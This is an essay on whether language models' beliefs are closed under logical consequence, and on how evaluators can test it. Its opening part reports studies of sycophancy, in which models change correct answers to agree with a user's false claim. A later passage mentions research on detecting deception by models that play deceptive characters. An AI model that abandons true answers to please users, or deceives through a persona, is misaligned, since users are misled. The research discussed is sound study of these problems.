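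A user who asks "Vienna is a seaport, isn't it?" therefore spoils the test. The simplest precaution is to ask without expressing a view. To measure the user's influence, the evaluator first has to find out what the model answers without it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers correctly with the options in either order, and then adds a user's wrong opinion.

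A model that gives a sycophantic answer may no longer believe what it said before. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether such answers are insincere by telling models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. If the models were just humouring the user, they should have returned to their own answers when the user would not see them. But the user's false claim moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, although separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answers.

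Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat the user's claim partly as evidence and give it too much weight. In a further comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 98% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. The suggestion was correct in half of these questions, so Opus 5 also rejected good corrections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that a model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs its confidence in the original one. Two models could therefore give the user's claim equal weight but change their answers at different rates because they differ in confidence.

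If this account is right, a model that denies a conclusion after a user's remark may be honestly reporting a belief that the remark has just changed. In that case, the assumption that the model accepts the premises fails. The model affirmed them in one conversation, but may no longer accept them in the one where it denies the conclusion.

A prompt can also put a model in a role where it states claims it doesn't believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests for this with a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes its earlier claim. This test has limited use after a closure failure, because it assumes that the model draws consequences from what it believes, and the failure puts that assumption in doubt.

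### A test in which every option is correct

Even with perfect elicitation, most closure tests measure a mix of consistency and ability. A model that knows every answer will look consistent even if it never relates one answer to another, because true answers cannot contradict each other. Ordinary mistakes will make a model look inconsistent, as the independent-error baseline showed.

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) separates inconsistency from a wrong first answer by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. It then examines whether the model's beliefs remain consistent as the text continues. In an invented example, a sequence begins 2, 4, and the model must choose 6 or 8 as the next number. Both are acceptable, since the rule could be to add two or to double. If the model chooses 8 but later says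 the rule is to add two, it has contradicted its own choice, and the evaluator cannot attribute this to a wrong first answer.

The design also separates reasoning failures from biases towards particular options. Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased the number of logical failures. They infer that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent answers do not always occur together.

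The test uses a single text that grows longer, so the model can see its earlier choice, unlike in a cross-query test. A model that chose 6 in one conversation and named doubling in another might have no settled belief about the sequence. Evaluators would need to check for this before using any-option-correct questions across conversations.

### When the answer key is open to dispute

In the examples so far, the conclusion follows from the premises. In some published tests that is debatable, most often because of the word "if". Many tests treat a conditional and its contrapositive as equivalent, but Holliday and colleagues give a counterexample. Someone looking at a light drizzle can truthfully say "if it's raining, then it's not raining hard". The contrapositive, "if it's raining hard, then it's not raining", is absurd.

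The equivalence comes from classical logic, which counts "if p then q" as true whenever p is false or q is true. Holliday and colleagues report that specialists almost universally reject this as an account of the English word "if". On the classical account, for example, "no student will fail if she studies hard" would entail that every student will study hard. Inferences that add a condition are also disputed. "If the match is struck, it will light" does not seem to imply that the match will light if it is soaked and then struck.

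This objection affects some of the earlier results more than others. ConsistencyBench marks a model as failing if it affirms a conditional and denies its contrapositive, so its score depends on whether contraposition is valid for the conditionals it uses. The objection is less likely to explain GPT-5.4-mini's 72.4% on contrapositives in CRTBench, because the contrapositive version of that test's rain question is a case of modus tollens, the step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", which Holliday and colleagues list among the uncontroversial inferences.

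The word "all" raises a different problem. In traditional logic, "all S are P" implies that some S are P. In modern logic it does not, because "all S are P" is true when there are no S. A person can accept that all trespassers will be prosecuted without accepting that there will be any trespassers.

Jiang and colleagues used the traditional rule in their answer key, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 77.1% on the relations between statements with "all", "no" and "some". Almost all of its errors were on the four of the twelve relations that hold only if some S exist. It scored between 22.8% and 38% on those four, and between 98.8% and 100% on the other eight. That is roughly what one would expect from a model that usually followed the modern rule.

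But o3 did not follow it everywhere. In another task from the same benchmark, o3 accepted the step from "all S are P" to "some P are S" 96.8% of the time, although that step also requires some S to exist. The subjects were also real classes such as mammals, so the model could have supplied the missing premise itself. The most likely explanation is that o3 interpreted "all" differently in different tasks. That is a reasoning fault, but it is different from failing to see what follows. An evaluator can remove the doubt by stating in the question that at least one S exists, or by using only inferences that no school of logic disputes.

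### When it is rational not to accept a consequence

A believer can also accept every premise, see that the conclusion follows, and still be right to withhold assent, because small uncertainties accumulate. Let the uncertainty of a claim be 1 minus the credence in it. A valid conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Therefore

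uncertainty(conclusion) ≤ uncertainty(premise 1) + … + uncertainty(premise n).

If a valid argument has four premises with a credence of 0.95 each, its conclusion can have a credence as low as 0.80, because the premises' uncertainties of 0.05 can add up to 0.20. This happens when no two premises can be false together and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. A model that affirmed only claims with a credence of at least 0.9 would then affirm all four premises but not the conclusion, without making any error of reasoning.

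Under the bound, uncertainty about the premises can justify declining to affirm a conclusion much more easily than it can justify denying it. To deny a conclusion sensibly, a model needs a credence below 0.5 in it, which takes at least eleven premises if each has a credence of 0.95. With only two premises, their combined uncertainty must be more than 0.5, as it is when the model has a credence of 0.7 in each. For example, a model that was only 70% sure that Vienna is in Austria, and 70% sure that Austria has no coast, could rationally deny that Vienna is away from the sea. Few models that affirm those premises are likely to be so unsure of them.

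The bound does not excuse a failure to affirm what follows from a single premise, because the conclusion is then at least as probable as the premise. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) studies the view that it is rational to believe a claim when its probability reaches some threshold above one half. Beliefs that meet the threshold therefore always include the consequences of each one taken singly. They may include both p and q without including "p and q", so the paper can trace every breach of closure to conjunctions.

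Two well-known paradoxes arise from this gap. One is the lottery paradox, which Flaminio and colleagues credit to Kyburg. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs entail that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. This is consistent with the bound, because a hundred uncertainties of 0.01 add up to 1, so the conclusion can have a credence of 0.

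The preface paradox, credited to Makinson, concerns an author who believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. Harman makes the same point about fallible people. If the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is only about 5%. The uncertainties sum to 3, so the bound sets no lower limit on the credence in the whole book. Unlike the beliefs in the lottery case, the book's claims could still all be true.

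The threshold view does not always break closure. Flaminio and colleagues prove that the beliefs are closed exactly when there is a strongest believed claim and each situation that makes it true is more probable than all the situations that make it false combined. In the lottery, the hundred outcomes are equally probable, so no claim that rules out even one outcome passes this test. Everyday beliefs about geography come much closer to passing, because one version of the map usually has nearly all the probability.

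An evaluator can allow for uncertainty by using few premises and measuring the model's credences. If the model's credence in the conclusion is lower than its credences in the premises permit, it has made a mistake, whatever threshold it uses for answering yes. An evaluator who asks only for a yes or no can't tell this mistake from reasonable caution.

### How much a single denial should count

A denial with several possible explanations is still evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its weight. Suppose that, before the test, an evaluator thinks it as likely as not that a model encodes the consequence, meaning that it holds it internally in some form. The evaluator estimates that the model would deny the consequence with probability 0.2 if it encodes it, because of the faults described above, and with probability 0.6 if it does not. (All the numbers are invented.) After a denial, the probability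 that the model encodes the consequence is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The denial has halved the probability to one in four. Suppose that neutral wording, reversed options and the other controls reduce the probability of a mistaken denial from 0.2 to 0.02 and leave the 0.6 unchanged. The same calculation then gives 0.01 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.03. The model gave the same answer in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the controls.

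Repeating the question takes less effort, but it may not give the same certainty, because the answers may not be independent. If they were, five denials would lower the probability that the model encodes the consequence from 0.5 to about 0.004. But suppose the 0.2 arises because one question in five has a wording that leads the model to deny the claim every time. Suppose also that a model which does not encode the consequence answers just as consistently, so that it gives five denials with probability 0.6. Five denials are then no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 0.25.

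Some evidence suggests that steadiness of this kind misleads. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that a model can give the same answer to a factual question every time and still abandon it after a mild change in the surrounding text. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, models produced a series of answers to one question, and the probabilities drifted at first and then settled. A long run of matching answers may therefore show only that the model's probabilities have settled.

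Varying the question is more useful. Three denials with independent errors lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.04, nearly as low as a single well-controlled question would. But new wording alone does not make the errors independent. A model that tends to reject any claim will reject three paraphrases of "Vienna lies away from the sea" as easily as one, so at least one of the questions should ask whether Vienna is on the coast.

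## Belief as a pattern in conduct, and the denial that language models have beliefs

Suppose the model still denies that Vienna lies away from the sea after the evaluator has controlled for wording, the order of options and the user's influence. Whether the model lacks the belief then depends on what a belief is. Many philosophers hold that believing something consists in how one speaks and acts, or would in other circumstances. Sceptics reply that a language model is not the kind of thing that has beliefs, or that the three answers may not come from one believer.

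### Dispositions

According to dispositionalism, to believe a claim is to have a suitable set of dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Stalnaker's version, in which someone believes a claim if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where that claim and their other beliefs were true. For example, a traveller who wants to swim in the sea and believes that Vienna lies inland will book a hotel somewhere else. The definition mentions desires because a belief alone predicts no particular action, since a traveller who hates the sea might choose Vienna because of the same belief. For a language model, the nearest thing to a desire may be its steady tendency to help with the task the user sets.

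The best argument for this view is that it matches how people ascribe beliefs to one another. We can conclude that a neighbour believes it is raining without examining her brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs without being sure whether they were conscious.

If dispositionalism is right, believing that Vienna lies away from the sea consists partly in being disposed to answer "yes" when asked whether it does. So a model that shows a closure failure by reliably answering "no" lacks part of the belief. But it may have the other parts. Suppose the same model recommends Trieste to a user in Vienna who wants a beach holiday, and corrects a short story in which the heroine watches the tide from her Vienna balcony. It then speaks and acts in most of the ways we would expect of a believer,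 and the reasonable conclusion is that it partly has the belief.

In Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, the profile of a belief includes dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences, and anything with only some of these is a borderline believer. A model without conscious experience would therefore be at best a borderline case, however consistent its answers were. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that belief does not require consciousness, and say that few theories of belief have required it.

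When a model denies a consequence of its premises, that also counts against its believing the premises. Part of believing that Austria has no coast is being ready to say that Austrian cities are not on the coast. A model that affirmed the general claim but put Vienna, Graz and Linz by the sea would have little of that belief beyond affirming the sentence.

### Interpretation

Interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, starts from the person trying to make sense of a system's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

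Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that to explain a system's behaviour well enough, the hypothesis that it has beliefs and desires must be simpler than its rivals and make accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Cell biology could in principle explain why a woman buys a cup of coffee, but it is far simpler to say that she wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground would, because it is just as simple and predicts more. Some versions of the theory would count thermometers as believers. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett replies with a similar comparison, on which a system has beliefs only if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact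 does.

The assumption of rationality connects interpretationism with closure. In a separate post on the psychology of language models, Wilder points out that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. An interpreter therefore needs a standard for how beliefs, evidence and actions should fit together, and drawing easy consequences is part of any such standard. A closure failure is a case in which the interpreter wrongly predicts that the model will draw such a consequence.

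How much one wrong prediction matters depends on the others. Suppose an interpreter has seen a model respond to 100 requests that turn on where Vienna is. If "the model believes that Vienna lies inland" predicts 95 of the responses, it is a good interpretation, and the denial is one of five exceptions. If it predicts only 55, while "the model believes that Vienna is on the coast" predicts the other 45, neither hypothesis is much use. An interpretationist could then say that there is no fact about which of the two the model believes. (Representational theories, on which a belief is an internal state that helps to produce the responses, leave room for such a fact.)

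Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both theories to language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in a system that stores observations and makes plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a written backstory and a running record of its memories, which the model used to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like this have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory, and on every viable dispositionalist theory that does not require consciousness. Their case is weaker for a model answering isolated questions, because its answers do not draw on a shared memory record.

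### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether ascribing beliefs to language models helps predict what they do. They assumed that a model has a degree of belief about each uncertain yes-or-no question, represented it by a number z between 0 and 1, and asked how well z predicts the model's responses. This number is a latent variable, meaning that the researchers don't observe it directly but infer it from the responses.

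The cases came from three domains, with 500 from each. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The game cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the question was whether a particular player was one. In the scientific cases, the model read the materials of a social science experiment, and the question was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

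Smolin and Wilder prompted the model in 16 ways for each case. In three of the prompts, they asked how likely the answer was "yes", requesting a number in one, a choice among five probability ranges in another, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in the third. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain request, and the other 12 presented four decision problems, each in three framings.

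| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: points won if the answer is "yes" (1 point lost if "no") | Cost of a missed case, compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

The framings in each row are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4.

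A single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder required a very simple rule. For each decision,

logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants fitted to that prompt. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, and the value of z at that point is its decision threshold. For example, if β is 3 and α is 4.16, the threshold is 0.2. A model with those constants would act about 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 95% of the time when z is 0.4. To tie z to the scale of probability, the researchers assumed that the numerical answers scatter around it.

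They fitted the constants on some of the cases and tested them on others. In each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. The main score was concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases in which the model's responses differed; guessing scores 0.5.

Predictability broadly rose with general capability across the nine models, which ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Highly capable models had concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower, and even those scores may be somewhat too high, because Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which a model gave even one unreadable response. This removed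 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

More complicated versions of the analysis, with two latent numbers or a more flexible decoding rule, predicted no better. For the most capable models, the simple rule also worked for a framing or domain that the researchers had left out of the fitting. A single question was nearly enough to measure the belief, since for the best models the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

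Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models. For an interpretationist, that is close to saying these models have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind.

### Contradictory answers on mismatched scales

Smolin and Wilder's most useful finding for closure testing is about answers that seem incompatible. Suppose a model says a patient has a 60% chance of having kidney disease but turns down a bet that wins two points if the patient has it and loses one if not. At 60%, the bet has an expected gain of 0.8 points (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1), and anyone who puts the probability above 33.3% should take it, so the model seems to have no settled view about the patient.

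But suppose also that the model declines all such bets when its degree of belief is below 0.7 and accepts them when it is above. Its responses then depend on one number in a regular way, although its threshold for accepting is far from the one the odds imply. An observer who knew this could predict both the 60% and the refusal.

Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in the less capable models. The decision thresholds differed between supposedly equivalent framings, and were often higher when the prompt described the action as a bet, which they note risk aversion could justify. In the strongest models, these differences were mostly absent and the thresholds were closest to those in the prompts. They suggest that it is useful to describe even the weaker models as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

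The same thing could happen in the Vienna test. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.85 in each premise and 0.8 in the conclusion. These credences are coherent, since the conclusion's uncertainty of 0.2 is less than the premises' combined uncertainty of 0.3. The model says "yes" to most questions when its credence is above 0.5, but to questions containing "away from the sea" only when it is above 0.9. It will affirm both premises and deny the conclusion, so its answers contradict each other even though its credences are coherent. An evaluator could check for this by using the same phrase about many towns, some more obviously inland than others. If the model says "yes" only for the most obvious ones, the phrase has a high threshold.

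Smolin and Wilder did not test entailment, because all 16 prompts about each patient concern the same claim rather than others that follow from it. A model could use one steady number for "Vienna is in Austria" and another for "Vienna lies away from the sea", and the two numbers could still violate closure. Smolin and Wilder also supplied the evidence in every prompt and asked the model to reason before answering. The model could therefore form the beliefs on the spot, like Joe's belief about the eggs, so the results are weak evidence about stored beliefs.

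The variable z is a statistical summary of responses, and no one observed it inside a model. A system could produce the same pattern without any common internal state. For example, sixteen separate formulas that gave age and diabetes the same relative weight would also produce outputs that one number predicts. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

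### The case against belief in a bare model

Shanahan (2022) gives the best-known reasons for that denial in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He begins with the bare model, meaning the network and its trained settings without the software that manages a conversation. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the bare model produces the words most likely to come next, "Neil Armstrong". It does the same with "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and "Twinkle twinkle", although for a human reader the first completion is true of the real world, the second is true only in a novel, and the third, "little star", is neither true nor false.

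Shanahan concludes that ascribing knowledge of facts to the bare model is a category mistake. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which is nonsense. He accepts that a model stores or encodes knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

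A complete question-answering system is at least the right sort of thing to have beliefs, but Shanahan thinks a simple one has none. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask someone who knows, think it through or argue about it, and can change their mind as a result. Belief requires this ability to change one's mind in response to evidence from the world. A simple system cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, so it cannot take full part in what Shanahan calls the language game of truth.

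If Shanahan is right that language models have no beliefs, the model that denies that Vienna is inland has not failed to believe a consequence of its beliefs. Its answers, and even a perfect score on a closure test, would show only which sentences its training made probable. Shanahan is more cautious about denying that models can reason. Logic does not depend on subject matter, so a system with no access to the world could still draw valid conclusions from the premises in a prompt.

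Shanahan's argument against simple systems rests on what they cannot do. That is a claim about conduct, so a dispositionalist could accept it and say that such systems lack an important part of the profile of belief. The argument has less force against systems that can do more. Shanahan grants that it becomes more compelling to treat a system as a believer if it regularly consults a factual website and corrects itself, though he stresses how different it remains from a human being. His later *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes systems built on language models as mind-like entities that deserve serious philosophical treatment. Many current assistants search the web, run code and correct their answers, but an evaluator who switches off search and other tools for a closure test is again testing something close to the simple system he discussed in 2022.

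Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the model did not affirm the premises, and its "no" about Vienna did not deny anything, so there is no closure failure to explain.

### Marion Starlight and quasi-belief

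Lederman and Mahowald take seriously the idea that a language model is a tool for passing on human writing, like a library or a photocopier. They argue that even new sentences can get their meaning from the model's training texts. But new names are harder to explain this way. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably no training text used it for him.

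The simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about her, most of which would require it to draw consequences from what it has already said. If interpretationism is true, the success of such explanations is evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, but they do not claim to have shown that interpretationism is true.

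The increase may be small. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.3 in interpretationism, and the example raises the probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8 if interpretationism is true but changes nothing if it is false. The reader's overall credence should then rise by 0.09 (0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5)). The evidence is also limited. Lederman and Mahowald describe a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture and names its parts, but they assume that models can pass it and leave its reliability to later work.

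In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Chalmers uses this condition only to define his term, whereas interpretationists offer it as a theory of belief. Someone who agrees with Shanahan can therefore accept that a model quasi-believes that Vienna is in Austria. Evaluators can then test whether a model's quasi-beliefs are closed under entailment without first settling whether they are beliefs.

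The drawback is that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, which Chalmers calls "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a very basic early chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to learn more about the person typing, although it seems different in kind from a modern model. This is a fair objection to the term as an account of minds, but it matters less for closure testing, because ELIZA would do badly on a closure test. A capable model differs from a vacuum cleaner in how many quasi-beliefs it has and how well they fit together, and a closure test measures part of that difference.

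### Played characters

Congdon's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model's quasi-beliefs change at once if a user tells it to act as a villain. Congdon thinks the model is better described as a simulator, which predicts what a helpful assistant or a villain would say, than as something with views of its own.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the problem this causes for researchers who study deception. Most language models have the default persona of a helpful and honest assistant, but they readily take on others. When a model playing a deceptive character says something false, it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a part. A prompt, like a user's remark, can seem to change what the model believes.

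Closure applies to the beliefs of a single believer. An actress who plays a geographer on Monday and a drunken sailor on Tuesday may say on Monday that Vienna is in Austria and on Tuesday that it is a seaport. Neither character has made contradictory claims, and the actress has not asserted anything. Similarly, if a model voices different characters in different conversations, failing a cross-query test may not show that any single believer fails to affirm the consequences of its beliefs.

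A change of character cannot excuse every failure. An evaluator who keeps the elicitation the same gives the model no obvious reason to change character between questions. Subramaniam's models contradicted themselves more often when the configuration changed, as one would expect if they were shifting between characters, but they still contradicted themselves when it stayed the same. And if an interpreter may suppose that the character has changed whenever two answers conflict, no set of answers would count as inconsistent. Anyone who blames a change of character should be able to point to other signs of it, such as a change in tone or in the answers to unrelated questions.

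### Which entity holds the belief

Wilder asks whether a model is better seen as a platform that simulates many agents, each with its own beliefs, or as one agent with beliefs beneath its personas. Contradictions between personas might show that the model's beliefs are incoherent if it is one agent, but they are ordinary disagreements between different agents if it is a platform.

Chalmers considers several other candidates for what a user is talking to. As Congdon summarises the argument, the trained model is only a set of numbers that does nothing until hardware runs it. A particular piece of hardware is not the interlocutor either, because it handles many users at once and a conversation can move between machines. Even the model can change partway through a conversation, apparently without destroying the interlocutor. Chalmers therefore favours the thread, a series of processing steps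 that each receive the record of the conversation so far. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* relays his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real even though it runs on many machines around the world.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, because one step of a conversation may run on a machine in Vancouver and the next on one in Virginia. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that he is looking for this character inside the machines, when it emerges from the exchange between user and model.

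Keeling and Street compare this exchange with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum a bard. Ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps us predict the game, but we can predict it more simply and reliably by ascribing beliefs only to Roberta and Callum, so the characters do not have minds. They argue that no simpler description predicts a conversation with a language model as well, so it is plausible that the character in that conversation has a mind. They defend this only on the assumption that interpretationism may be true.

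Both proposals complicate the cross-query test. If the believer is a thread, or a character that exists within one conversation, then an evaluator who asks about Vienna in three separate conversations has questioned three believers. One affirmed that Austria has no coast, another affirmed that Vienna is in Austria, and the third denied that Vienna is inland. The third is mistaken about Vienna, but none of them has failed closure. The evaluator can call the three answers a closure failure only by ascribing the beliefs to something the conversations share, such as the trained model.

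How much they share is partly an empirical question, which Smolin and Wilder investigated with a branching experiment. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without having to settle on a probability. It then gave a probability five times starting from each piece, making 750 answers per model in each domain. The reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case, whereas it would have made no difference if the trained model alone fixed the belief.

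They then had each model write 20 pieces of reasoning per case and respond to all 16 prompts after each one. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict responses that followed another, so conversations with the same trained model tended to share beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of responses followed the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder infer that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of a particular conversation from those of the trained model.

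It is unclear how far this applies to Vienna. Sensible reasoning can go either way on whether a player is a werewolf, and neither model was among the strongest in the study. Knowing that half of the variation comes from reasoning also doesn't tell us how large the variation is. If a model's credence that Vienna is in Austria always lies between 0.98 and 1, the source of the variation makes no practical difference. For well-known facts, then, we can reasonably treat separate conversations as drawing on the same beliefs, and a repeated failure counts against the trained model. For uncertain questions, a single run may reflect only one line of reasoning, which is a further reason to repeat each question.

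Asking all three questions in one conversation would ensure that they went to the same thread, but it would also let the model copy its earlier answers, which the cross-query test guards against.

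## Belief as an internal state that produces answers

On a dispositional view, a model that reliably denies that Vienna is inland lacks part of the belief that Vienna is inland. Representationalists hold instead that a belief is an internal state with content that can be true or false, and that this state helps cause what the believer says and does. On their view, a model's answers are evidence of its beliefs, as a cough is evidence of an infection. The model could believe that Vienna is inland and still answer "no" when asked whether it is, because something else affected the answer.

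### The case for inner states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then thinks about other things for several days. When a video about molluscs comes on, Kai remembers the fact and mentions it. It is natural to say that Kai stored something while reading, and that this later helped cause the remark. According to the Encyclopedia, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this picture.

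A dispositionalist can reply that Kai was ready to make the remark all along. But a representationalist can explain what made Kai ready, and why people with the same belief behave differently. Someone who believes it is raining cannot reach for an umbrella if they have just become paralysed, and a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. For a representationalist, both people have the belief, but something blocks its usual effects. A dispositionalist has to add conditions, such as that the Muscovite would speak up if it were safe, and many of these mention other beliefs and desires. It may be unfair to demand a complete list, though, since even physical laws often hold only when other things are equal.

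This view can conflict with how people ordinarily attribute beliefs. Suppose an alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Most people would say he believes a field goal is worth three points, without asking what is in his head. A representationalist has to say they would be wrong if his head turned out to contain no representations. The usual reply is that nothing could behave like Rudolfo without representations, but a dispositionalist can accept this and still say that the behaviour is what matters for belief.

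For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a stored representation counts as a belief only if it plays the right role, which includes being available for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what one wants. Fred Dretske started from systems whose function is to track the world. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water with little oxygen, so their magnetic system has the function of indicating where such water is. Dretske thought belief required many such systems, acquired partly through learning, integrated with one another and ready to guide behaviour, so he did not count the bacteria's system as belief.

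Schwitzgebel objects to representationalism on the grounds that a representation is either stored or not, while many believers are somewhere in between. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) argues that representationalism can explain such cases. When the model denies that Vienna is inland but sends a user in Vienna to Trieste for a beach holiday, a representationalist could say that it believes Vienna is inland and that something distorts one of its answers. Alternatively, the model could store both "Vienna is inland" and "Vienna is on the coast" and retrieve them in different circumstances. Dispositionalism does not allow the model to fully believe both, because nothing can have both complete patterns of behavior at once.

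### Whether language models have inner representations

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the conditions for representation set by several theories. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules or pictures of the board. Its developers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The activations therefore carry information about the board, as Dretske's theory requires.

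Fodor also requires a representation to have effects. A probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it, even if Othello-GPT never computed the board. So the researchers altered the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model also performed equally well on games that began with an opening excluded from its training.

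This is good evidence of representation, but Othello is an unusually simple case, because the board position determines which moves are legal and tracking it is most of the task. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite later work in which models that did well on standard tests varied in how coherent their internal models were. They think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive, so they do not infer that language models have beliefs.

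### Stored sentences

If a model has inner representations, what it can fail to believe depends on how they are organised. Fodor thought that beliefs are like sentences in an inner language. His main reason was that thoughts seem to have reusable parts, since anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Some evidence suggests that language models have such structure. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes work by Feng and colleagues, who decoded facts such as that Greg lives in Italy, using one probe to identify names, another to identify countries, and a third to determine which name went with which country. However, the prompt had supplied these facts, so the result does not show how models store what they learned in training.

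If beliefs are like stored sentences, a model can hold "Austria has no sea coast" and "Vienna is in Austria" without holding "Vienna lies away from the sea". Similarly, changing the stored sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "the peak is 20 km north of the river" does not change any other stored sentence. The model has to infer the consequences, and it may fail to do so. This view therefore explains closure failures easily. It has more trouble explaining why many beliefs seem to change at once when one of them does, because each change would need a separate inference.

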